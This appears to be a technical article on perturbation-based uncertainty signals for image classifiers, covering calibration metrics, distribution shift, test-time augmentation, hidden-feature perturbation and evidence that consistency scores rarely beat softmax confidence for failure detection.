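# How reliable perturbation-based uncertainty signals are under distribution shift

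## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A perturbation-based uncertainty signal estimates how far to trust a single output of a machine-learning model. To compute one, an engineer alters the input slightly, runs the same model on each altered copy and examines how the outputs change. If a classifier labels a photograph "bear" but switches to "ape" when the photograph is rotated by two degrees, the first label looks unreliable. The procedure works on a model already in use, without retraining, but requires one extra run per copy.

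Perturbation-based uncertainty signals are useful to have because accuracy on a test set describes a model on average and doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the example of a radiology triage tool, which for each image must either act on its output or pass the case to a person. The choice is hardest under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner or sees a different mix of patients. Whether a perturbation signal helps there depends on what it is used for and on what the model's ordinary output already provides.

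### From logits to confidence

A classifier with $K$ classes first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts the first class, and its softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.66. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, here 1.0. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, depends on all the probabilities. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. In this example it is 0.85, and the maximum is 1.10.

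The three numbers are closely related. The margin determines the ratio of the top two probabilities (a margin of 1.0 means the top class is $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ times as probable as the second), and with only two classes all three rank inputs identically. With more classes the rankings can differ a little, because the margin ignores every class below the top two. Each number needs only one run of the model, so they are the obvious baseline for any method that needs several.

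Softmax guarantees only that a classifier's outputs are positive and sum to 1, so a confidence of 0.66 need not mean that the classifier is right 66% of the time.

### Three jobs for an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score may be used as the probability that a prediction is correct. It is calibrated if that probability matches how often such predictions are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself, as a doctor might when weighing a 0.8 chance of cancer against the risks of a biopsy.

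Another use is failure detection, which means ranking likely errors above likely successes. Only the order matters, so a score from 0 to 5,000 can work as well as a probability. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that an engineer can set a cut-off such as "filter 20% of cases" on validation data without calibrating the score.

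A score may also be used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means identifying inputs that did not come from the training distribution, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. This can conflict with failure detection. If a classifier correctly labels a blurred photograph of a bear, flagging the photograph is a success for an OOD detector but a false alarm for a failure detector. Flagging an ordinary, sharp photograph that the classifier mislabels has the opposite result.

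Jaeger and colleagues object that most OOD research is presented as a way to detect a classifier's failures but tests something else. The objection seems right wherever a classifier has a defined task, and they exempt anomaly detection, where there may be no task labels. Deployed systems also receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current metrics largely treat the two separately.

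### Metrics

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but a model can achieve it even if its confidence doesn't distinguish between individual inputs. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) describes ten images, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time has an ECE of exactly 0, because its accuracy is also 0.7. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall.

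The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of input $i$ and 0 for the others. Lower is better. (Some papers, among them Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.) Reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule; ECE is not one. The Brier score splits into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is how mixed the labels are to begin with, resolution is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, and reliability, despite its name,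 is the calibration error. A change in the Brier score may therefore come from better calibration or from better separation.

AUROC is the common measure of ranking. In failure detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. OOD detection uses the same calculation with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in place of "correct" and "wrong", so "AUROC 0.9" is ambiguous unless the labels are specified.

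The risk-coverage curve shows how a ranking would perform in use, when the least trusted predictions are withdrawn first. Coverage is the fraction of predictions that remain, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better.

AUROC is computed on the classifier's own errors, so a method that changes the predictions also changes which errors its score has to detect. Adding a few errors that are easy to spot can even raise the AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for this reason, since it also penalizes a method for the errors it causes. However, AURC alone does not show whether accuracy or ranking has changed. The choice of metric matters for perturbation signals because averaging the probabilities over altered copies can change the predicted class, while a disagreement score leaves the original prediction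 unchanged.

### Ten invented predictions

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking predictions, or the reverse. Suppose two models classify the same ten inputs into two classes and make the same three mistakes, differing only in their confidence.

| Input | Prediction | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
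| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 8 | right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. It is right on four of the five inputs where its confidence is 0.80 and three of the five where it is 0.60, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is poor at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Counting ties as half, A gives the correct prediction higher confidence in 13 of the 21 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, for an AUROC of 0.62. The risk is 30% on all ten inputs and still 20% on the five where A is more confident.

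Model B is badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.70. Its ECE is 0.26 with bins of width 0.1 and 0.29 with bins of width 0.05, on the same predictions. Yet every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.95 removes all three errors while keeping 70% of the inputs. B also has the lower AURC, at about 0.05 against 0.23 for A, but A has the better Brier score, at 0.40 against 0.51.

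A's defect is more serious than B's. Given enough labelled data of the same kind, someone could repair B by remapping its scores, giving everything above 0.95 a high probability and everything below a low one. Remapping cannot repair A, because inputs 4 and 5 have the same score and only one of them is answered correctly. A perturbation signal that only improves calibration on familiar data therefore does something remapping could also do, whereas one that separates inputs 4 and 5 would add something remapping cannot. Under shift, remapping may no longer work, because the labelled data no longer match the inputs.

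### Kinds of shift

Calibration tends to worsen when the data shift, but "shift" covers several quite different events.

Corruption degrades the input without changing its true label, as when rain on a lens blurs a street scene. A new site or sensor changes how the data look more systematically. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from mammography, in which a classifier trained to assess breast density on images from one scanner is applied to images from others. Both are forms of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer is still one of the classes the model learned.

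In label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but the inputs within each class look the same. Suppose that half of a classifier's training images showed a disease, and that for a certain image it outputs a probability of 0.8, which was accurate for that population. The odds are 4 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the image itself supplies a factor of 4. If the classifier is then used in a screening programme where 5% of people are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the same image makes them 4 to 19. The correct probability is now 0.17, but the classifier still outputs 0.8. Since the image is unchanged, the shift can be detected only by looking at many cases together.

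Unseen classes are a more serious problem because any answer the classifier gives is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and then receives a picture of a meerkat or a house number. Softmax must still divide all the probability between "ape" and "bear". The meerkat is called near OOD because it is still an animal, and the house number is called far OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a case of covariate shift instead, since "ape" is still the correct label.

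Unlike all of these, attacked inputs come from an adversary who alters them deliberately. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in many small steps, each in a direction that increases the classifier's error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The classifier can then label a photograph of a bear "ape" with high confidence, even though a person sees no difference from the original.

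Real deployments often combine several shifts. In one retinal-screening case that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the country, patients, frequency of disease and equipment all change together, with cameras ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones. They warn that observations on synthetic corruptions may not hold for shifts like this, which is a reason for caution about any method tested mainly on added noise and blur.

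### Other methods, and two kinds of uncertainty

Temperature scaling, one of the established alternatives to perturbation signals, divides all the logits by a single constant $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen to best fit the labels of a held-out data set. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged or compared. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, so its prediction averages over many plausible networks. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible for large models, so practitioners approximate it. One approximation, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, runs a single network many times with random units switched off and treats the runs as samples from the distribution over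 networks.

Researchers often explain what these methods measure by distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data and would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities, as with a scan that is consistent with two diseases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink with more training data. The distinction is not entirely firm, because measuring additional features can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) observes. For the scan, a blood test might do this.

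With several models, a common formula splits the total. If model $m$ of $M$ gives probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $H$ is entropy and the last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. Let two models each give two classes 0.5 and 0.5. The total is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If instead one model is certain of the first class and the other of the second, the average is again 0.5 and 0.5 and the total again 0.69, but now all of it counts as epistemic.

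The formula does not fully measure what these labels describe. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and that with finite data the formula's terms can be very inaccurate estimates of how much uncertainty more data would remove and how much would remain. For example, if both models have learned the same mistake, they agree, so the epistemic term is zero even though the answer is wrong.

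Perturbation signals fit the scheme even less well. The formula compares different models on one input, while a perturbation signal compares one model's outputs on different versions of an input, and the two kinds of disagreement need not rise and fall together. Test-time augmentation, for example, combines a model's outputs over transformed copies of an input. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *VALUES* that two highly cited papers claim it captures aleatoric uncertainty, while a later paper claims it captures epistemic uncertainty. None of the three offered quantitative evidence for its claim.

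## How a perturbation signal is computed

The alterations used to compute a perturbation signal are called operators, and each should be small enough not to change the right answer. Researchers use different operators and different methods for turning the outputs on the original input and its $K$ altered copies into a score.

### Altering the input

Kalita and Singh's method, the Decision Consistency Framework, makes six altered copies of each image. The alterations are a 2-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression at quality 75.

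Other methods apply operators at random. In *Influence of uncertainty estimation techniques on false-positive reduction in liver lesion detection*, Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2022) rotated each scan by random angles of up to 45 degrees in either direction. They used ten copies of each scan and found that using more did not change the precision or recall of lesion detection. For a lung-screening model, *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) used 50 copies of each scan and altered them much more strongly.

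Whether an operator preserves the right answer depends on the task. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses flips and quarter turns on images of blood vessels, which can be identified in any orientation. A half turn would not suit handwritten digits, because it makes a 6 into a 9. The lung-screening developers acknowledge that smoothing and contrast changes may hide subtle features of a scan. They accepted this because they wanted to compare models under identical alterations and did not need a calibrated uncertainty for each patient.

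When a model outputs a whole image, such as a segmentation that labels every pixel, the engineer has to undo any flip or rotation in the outputs before comparing them. Otherwise, the left side of one output would be compared with the right side of another. Flips and quarter turns are convenient because they move pixels exactly, with no interpolation. The comparison gives a score for each pixel, and these scores must be combined into one number to flag whole images. Kahl and colleagues found that this step matters a great deal and that researchers often neglect it. A sum over pixels favours large objects, while a mean depends heavily on how much of the image the object fills.

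### Averaged confidence

One way to combine the outputs is to average them. If $T_k$ is the $k$-th operator and $p(x)$ the vector of class probabilities for input $x$, the test-time augmentation (TTA) average is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\bigl(T_k(x)\bigr)$$

Averaged confidence is the largest entry of $\bar p(x)$. The entropy of $\bar p(x)$ is a common alternative. Many implementations include the unaltered input as one of the $K$ copies.

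Bhat and colleagues derive this average from the same general formula that gives the averages for Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deep ensembles. Those methods average over sets of weights instead of versions of the input. An engineer can also average over both, but this requires running every version through every set of weights.

TTA began as a way to improve accuracy. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) describes earlier uses as ad hoc, with no theory behind them. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found that a simple average can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when it improves accuracy overall. They proposed learning how to combine the copies' predictions instead. Because averaging can change the prediction, the averaged confidence applies to the averaged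 prediction, not the original one.

### Disagreement scores

A disagreement score measures how much the outputs differ. Kalita and Singh define two such quantities and a combination of them. Let $\hat y$ and $c$ be the predicted class and softmax confidence on the original input, and $\hat y_k$ and $c_k$ the same for copy $k$. Label stability is the fraction of copies that keep the original label:

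$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[\hat y_k = \hat y]$$

Confidence deviation is the average change in the top probability:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c - c_k|$$

The consistency score is a weighted average of stability and the absence of deviation:

$$C = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)(1-D)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is useful only for ranking. It is not a probability, so a score of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance of being right.

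Another option is the mutual information between the prediction and the transformation, which Kahl and colleagues use:

$$I = H[\bar p(x)] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\bigl[p(T_k(x))\bigr]$$

This score uses the entropy formula for several models, with altered copies in place of the models. It is zero when every copy gives the same probabilities, and it grows as the prediction depends more on which operator was used. For a model that outputs a number, such as a distance, the usual disagreement score is the variance of the copies' outputs.

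### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a photograph "bear" with confidence 0.80, and six altered copies give the following outputs.

| Copy | Label | Confidence | Change in confidence | Probability of "bear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bear | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 2 | bear | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 3 | bear | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | bear | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | ape | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
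| 6 | bear | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

Five of the six copies keep the label, so label stability is 0.833. The changes in confidence add up to 0.32, and dividing by six gives a confidence deviation of 0.053. The consistency score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.053) = 0.890. Averaging the last column gives an averaged confidence of 0.72, and the predicted label is still "bear". The mutual information is 0.047, against a maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

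Confidence deviation is flawed because it compares top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. If copy 5 had given "ape" a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.60, the model would have changed its answer more drastically, yet the deviation would have fallen to 0.020 and the consistency score would have risen to 0.907. Kalita and Singh point out this problem and test versions that avoid it. One version tracks the probability of the original class. In the original example, that probability moves by 0.40 on copy 5, which raises the deviation to 0.087. The choice of definition made little difference in practice, with the consistency score's AUROC for failure detection ranging from 0.817 to 0.833 across four definitions of the deviation.

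They also found that no version of the signal detects one kind of badly underconfident model. After only 50 training steps, the final layer of one classifier was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.26. Its consistency score was about 0.94, within the normal range, because nearly equal probabilities hardly move when the image changes. Only comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy showed that it was underconfident.

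Averaged confidence and disagreement can perform very differently even when computed from the same runs. In a comparison of 13 networks, Kalita and Singh computed both from test-time augmentation (TTA) and used them to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.865, and label agreement 0.742. One likely reason is that label agreement is coarse, because with six copies it can take only seven values, and most inputs get the highest. A good result for averaged confidence is therefore not evidence that disagreement works, and a result reported only as "TTA" could refer to either.

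### Perturbing the network's hidden features

A method can also perturb one of the network's hidden layers instead of the input. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early systematic study of methods that need no retraining, compared one method that alters the input with two that alter the hidden features. Infer-transformation flips or rotates the input and requires no access to the model's internals. Infer-noise adds random noise to the features at one hidden layer, and infer-dropout sets random features there to zero. Both need access to the hidden features but not to the weights. All three methods use the variance of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty.

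They studied regression, where a model predicts numbers, because a classifier already provides a distribution over answers in its softmax output. A typical regression model provides only the number, with no built-in measure of confidence to compare with variance under perturbation. Success in regression therefore doesn't show that the same signal would improve on a classifier's own confidence.

The tasks were super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp image from a small one, and depth estimation, which estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. The super-resolution tests used up to eight flipped and rotated copies of each image. The depth tests used only a horizontal flip, because a network relies heavily on which way is up to judge depth. The table gives the correlation between each pixel's estimated uncertainty and its actual error, using the largest number of samples tested.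 SRGAN and SRresnet are versions of one super-resolution network trained with different objectives.

| Method | Retraining | SRGAN | SRresnet | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer-transformation | no | 0.394 | 0.269 | 0.208 |
| Infer-dropout | no | 0.376 | 0.303 | 0.284 |
| Infer-noise | no | 0.288 | 0.216 | 0.288 |
| MC dropout | yes | 0.379 | 0.322 | 0.134 |
| Deep ensemble | yes | 0.326 | 0.206 | – |
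| Network trained to predict its own uncertainty | yes | 0.393 | 0.393 | – |

Mi and colleagues concluded that their methods were comparable to, or better than, those that require training. That is fair for SRGAN, but on SRresnet the network trained to predict its own uncertainty clearly did better. The advantage on distance is also weak evidence, because the released network had dropout only just before its last layer, and they expected that retraining it with dropout earlier in the network would have removed it. They also report every method at its best setting, and finding the best layer or noise strength requires examples with known errors.

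Their theoretical argument shows what variance can and cannot reveal. Let $Z$ be the output under a random perturbation, $Y$ the true value and $C = |\mathbb E[Z] - Y|$ the error of the average output. Then for any $t$ greater than $C$,

$$P(|Z-Y|\ge t)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}$$

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often $Z$ is far from its average, and from the fact that the average is $C$ away from the truth. Low variance therefore makes large errors unlikely only if the average output is nearly right. Suppose a wall is 3 metres away and the outputs average 5 metres with a variance of 0.01. The bound limits the chance of an error above 2.5 metres to 4%, but it does not limit errors of up to 2 metres, which is the typical error here. $C$ is unknown in use, so Mi and colleagues use the variance alone. A stable error, meaning a wrong answer that stays the same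 on all the altered copies, then looks like a good answer.

The method requires "tolerable" perturbations, meaning ones that barely reduce accuracy, because a harsh perturbation increases both the variance and $C$ in the same inequality, which loosens the bound. Infer-dropout correlated best with the errors when it was applied at intermediate layers, where removing some features did little damage.

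#### Dropout in a network trained without it

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, examined why dropout is difficult to add after training. Only a narrow range of dropout rates is useful. A network trained without dropout hasn't learned to work with missing units, so its predictions quickly get worse as the rate rises. At a very low rate the predictions barely get worse, but their variance is far smaller than the squared errors it should match.

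One way to correct the size of the uncertainty is to keep the dropout rate low and multiply every variance by a constant. The best constant is the average ratio of squared error to variance on validation data, so this method requires some labelled data but no retraining. Rescaling alone doesn't change how inputs rank by uncertainty, but it can improve the ranking indirectly by making a lower dropout rate usable. *Rate-In* (2024) instead adjusts the dropout rate for each layer and each input, according to how much information the dropout destroys there.

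#### Learning the perturbation

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, train a small module to produce the perturbation. They insert it between two layers of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. The module receives the hidden features $m$ and outputs altered features $m'$. The remaining layers, $F$, turn both into predictions, and the signal is the difference between them. During training the module minimizes

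$$\|F(m)-F(m')\|_1-\lambda\,\|m'-m\|_1$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The module thus learns to change the features as much as it can while leaving the prediction alone. It learns to do so on familiar data, and the idea is that on an unfamiliar input it will fail, so that the prediction moves. A separate branch of the module estimates noise in the data directly, without comparing predictions.

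Xu and Fan compared CUPID with the methods of Mi and colleagues on super-resolution. On three sets of photographs, the correlations between CUPID's perturbation signal and the pixel errors were 0.416, 0.449 and 0.464. Rotating the input by quarter turns did slightly better, at 0.493, 0.490 and 0.465, while noise and dropout in the hidden features did worse on all three. CUPID's noise branch was best, at about 0.53. But on brain scans, which are very different from the photographs used to train the network, the perturbation signal did best.

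The module also did well at recognizing unfamiliar medical images. With a classifier trained to find glaucoma in eye photographs, it distinguished images in another collection, PAPILA, from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.733 for MC dropout. But both methods scored 0.77 at detecting the classifier's errors on familiar images. The comparison leaves out plain softmax confidence, so it is unclear whether the module improves on what the classifier already provides.

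CUPID requires training, which took more than seven hours for super-resolution. Once trained, it needs only one extra pass through part of the network. It processed the test images in 1.0 second, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 seconds for the methods that perturb repeatedly. Training is more worthwhile for a model that will process many inputs than for someone who wants to check a downloaded model quickly.

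### What the extra runs cost

A signal based on $K$ altered copies of an input needs $K+1$ passes through the model, including one for the original. The six operators of Kalita and Singh therefore require seven passes, but the measured slowdown ranged from 7.9 times for VGG-16, a large image classifier, to 15.2 times for MobileNetV2, a small one designed for phones. Making the copies also takes time, which probably explains why the slowdown was greater for the faster network. Processing the copies in parallel can shorten the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

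Using fewer operators takes less compute but changes the result. Kalita and Singh ranked their models by average consistency score and checked how well subsets of the operators reproduced the ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, a single operator scored 0.44 on average, three scored 0.68 and five scored 0.88. A model's consistency therefore holds only for the operators used to measure it.

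### Auditing the operators

An operator's name and nominal strength poorly predict how it affects a particular model. Kalita and Singh measured the distance between the original and perturbed images for each operator, and how often the predicted label changed. The table shows their averages over four networks for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and OCTMNIST, which contains small retinal scans in four. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

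| Operator | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Labels flipped, CIFAR-10 | Distance, OCTMNIST | Labels flipped, OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

JPEG compression changed the CIFAR-10 images half as much as the brightness adjustment did, but flipped almost eight times as many labels. It accounts for about 42% of the flips, so label stability on CIFAR-10 largely measures sensitivity to JPEG compression. On OCTMNIST, noise and blur together account for 79% of the flips. Because the same six operators measure different things on the two data sets, a stability of 0.9 on one isn't equivalent to 0.9 on the other.

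The 2-degree rotation left the OCTMNIST images unchanged. The scans are 28 pixels wide, so the outermost pixels lie 13.5 pixels from the centre line and the rotation shifts them by less than half a pixel. Because the software gives each pixel the value of the nearest original pixel, every pixel keeps its own value. The prediction for the rotated scan therefore always agrees with the original prediction, and label stability cannot fall below one sixth. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the shift at the edge just exceeds half a pixel and the rotation has an effect.

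Stronger operators do not always improve the signal. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six operators on CIFAR-10, the consistency score's AUROC for failure detection fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five levels to 0.755 at the strongest. Presumably the stronger operators also changed many correct predictions, the risk that led Mi and colleagues to call for tolerable perturbations.

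An audit should also check that perturbing an input doesn't change its correct answer. Kalita and Singh gave 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones to a model that can interpret pictures, without telling it the original labels, and it assigned all 420 to their original classes. No people checked the images, and the test covered only everyday photographs and scenes. It left out the retinal scans, where noise and blur flipped the most labels and a slight blur might plausibly hide a sign of disease.

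## Why disagreement often repeats what confidence already says

An altered copy of an input gets a new label only if the alteration moves the logits far enough for another class to overtake the predicted one. The change required depends on the logit margin, which is already known from the original run. Kalita and Singh base a proof and a large experiment on this point, and conclude that on unshifted images disagreement is mostly a noisier version of confidence that takes more computation, though averaging the outputs can still be worthwhile.

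### The flip inequality

Let $z$ be the logits on the original input, $a$ the predicted class and $\gamma$ the logit margin. An alteration changes the logits by $\Delta$, which has one entry per class and length $\lVert\Delta\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k\Delta_k^2}$. If the alteration changes the label, then

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The proof takes five steps.

1. If the label changes, some other class $j$ has drawn level with $a$ or overtaken it, so $z_j+\Delta_j\ge z_a+\Delta_a$.
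2. Rearranging gives $\Delta_j-\Delta_a\ge z_a-z_j$.
3. The margin is the gap between $a$ and its closest rival, so $z_a-z_j\ge\gamma$ whichever class $j$ is. Hence $\gamma\le\Delta_j-\Delta_a\le|\Delta_j|+|\Delta_a|$.
4. For any numbers $u$ and $v$, $(u-v)^2\ge0$, so $2uv\le u^2+v^2$ and $(u+v)^2\le2(u^2+v^2)$. Setting $u=|\Delta_j|$ and $v=|\Delta_a|$ gives $|\Delta_j|+|\Delta_a|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2+\Delta_a^2}$.
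5. $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ contains these two squares plus those of the other classes, which cannot be negative. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$.

The logits (4.0, 2.5, 0) give a softmax confidence of 0.81 and a margin of 1.5. If a slight blur changes them by (−0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the new logits are (3.6, 3.0, 0.1), which still favour the first class. The length of this change is about 0.65, and a change of that length can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt2$ times 0.65, or 0.92. Since 0.92 is less than 1.5, no change of that length can flip the label.

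Suppose JPEG compression changes the original logits by (−1.0, 0.8, 0). The length of this change is 1.28, and $\sqrt2$ times that is 1.81, which exceeds the original margin of 1.5, so a flip is possible. The new logits are (3.0, 3.3, 0), so the prediction does flip. The opposite change, (1.0, −0.8, 0), is just as long but doesn't cause a flip, because it widens the margin to 3.3.

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier or the alteration, so measurements can neither confirm nor refute it. Kalita and Singh checked it on their data only to make sure they had recorded the logits correctly, and they also use it to certify that some images are unlikely to flip. How much the logits move in practice does have to be measured. If they move about equally on all images, flips will occur mainly on images with small margins. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern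 in six language models tested on slightly edited French text. Correct answers became wrong most often when the top two probabilities had been close before the edit.

### The redundancy condition

Disagreement can still add information if wrong predictions respond differently to the perturbation than correct ones. For example, suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images the same logits, (4.0, 2.5, 0), and labels 800 of them correctly. If a blur flips 10% of the correct predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, 80 of the 100 flipped predictions were correct. This matches the 80% accuracy on all 1,000 images, so the flips are uninformative. If the blur instead flips 5% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, only 40 of the 120 flipped predictions were correct, so a flip is a useful warning of an error.

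Kalita and Singh state the general condition for redundancy. Label stability $S$ and confidence deviation $D$ depend only on the original logits $z$ and the changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K$ that the $K$ operators cause. Suppose that, among inputs with the same $z$, these changes are statistically independent of whether the prediction is correct. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid z,S,D)=P(\text{correct}\mid z)$$

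and no score computed from $z$, $S$ and $D$ can have a higher AUROC for failure detection than the best score computed from $z$ alone.

Softmax confidence may not be that best score, because it reduces all the logits to one number, and some other function of them might rank errors better. A disagreement score could therefore beat softmax confidence without containing any new information. A fair test has to measure whether disagreement improves on a good score computed from the original logits.

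Kalita and Singh observe that supporters of consistency scores usually argue from how often labels flip, and seldom compare the scores with confidence. A more specific way to test the condition is to take predictions with the same margin and check whether the logits of the wrong ones move further. Kalita and Singh expect a difference mainly where something, such as noise or an attack, has corrupted the original output.

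### Results on unshifted images

The study consists of 201 evaluations, each testing one classifier with one random seed on 1,000 images. The data sets are CIFAR-10, OCTMNIST, STL-10 (slightly larger photographs in ten classes) and Intel-Scene (landscapes and street scenes in six classes). Every combination of classifier and data set has three seeds.

Most of the classifiers are frozen, meaning that Kalita and Singh took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, left their weights fixed and trained only a new final layer. Some are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and others are vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. Another 14 networks had been trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10. The study also includes a varied set of 13 frozen networks and some small ensembles, each with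 five final layers on one shared network.

The table shows the average AUROC for failure detection.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
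| Varied set of 13 frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score is worse than softmax confidence in every row. For the frozen convolutional networks, it is worse by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it is worse on all four data sets. It is better than softmax confidence in six of the 36 transformer evaluations, all on STL-10, and in three of the 42 evaluations of fully trained networks.

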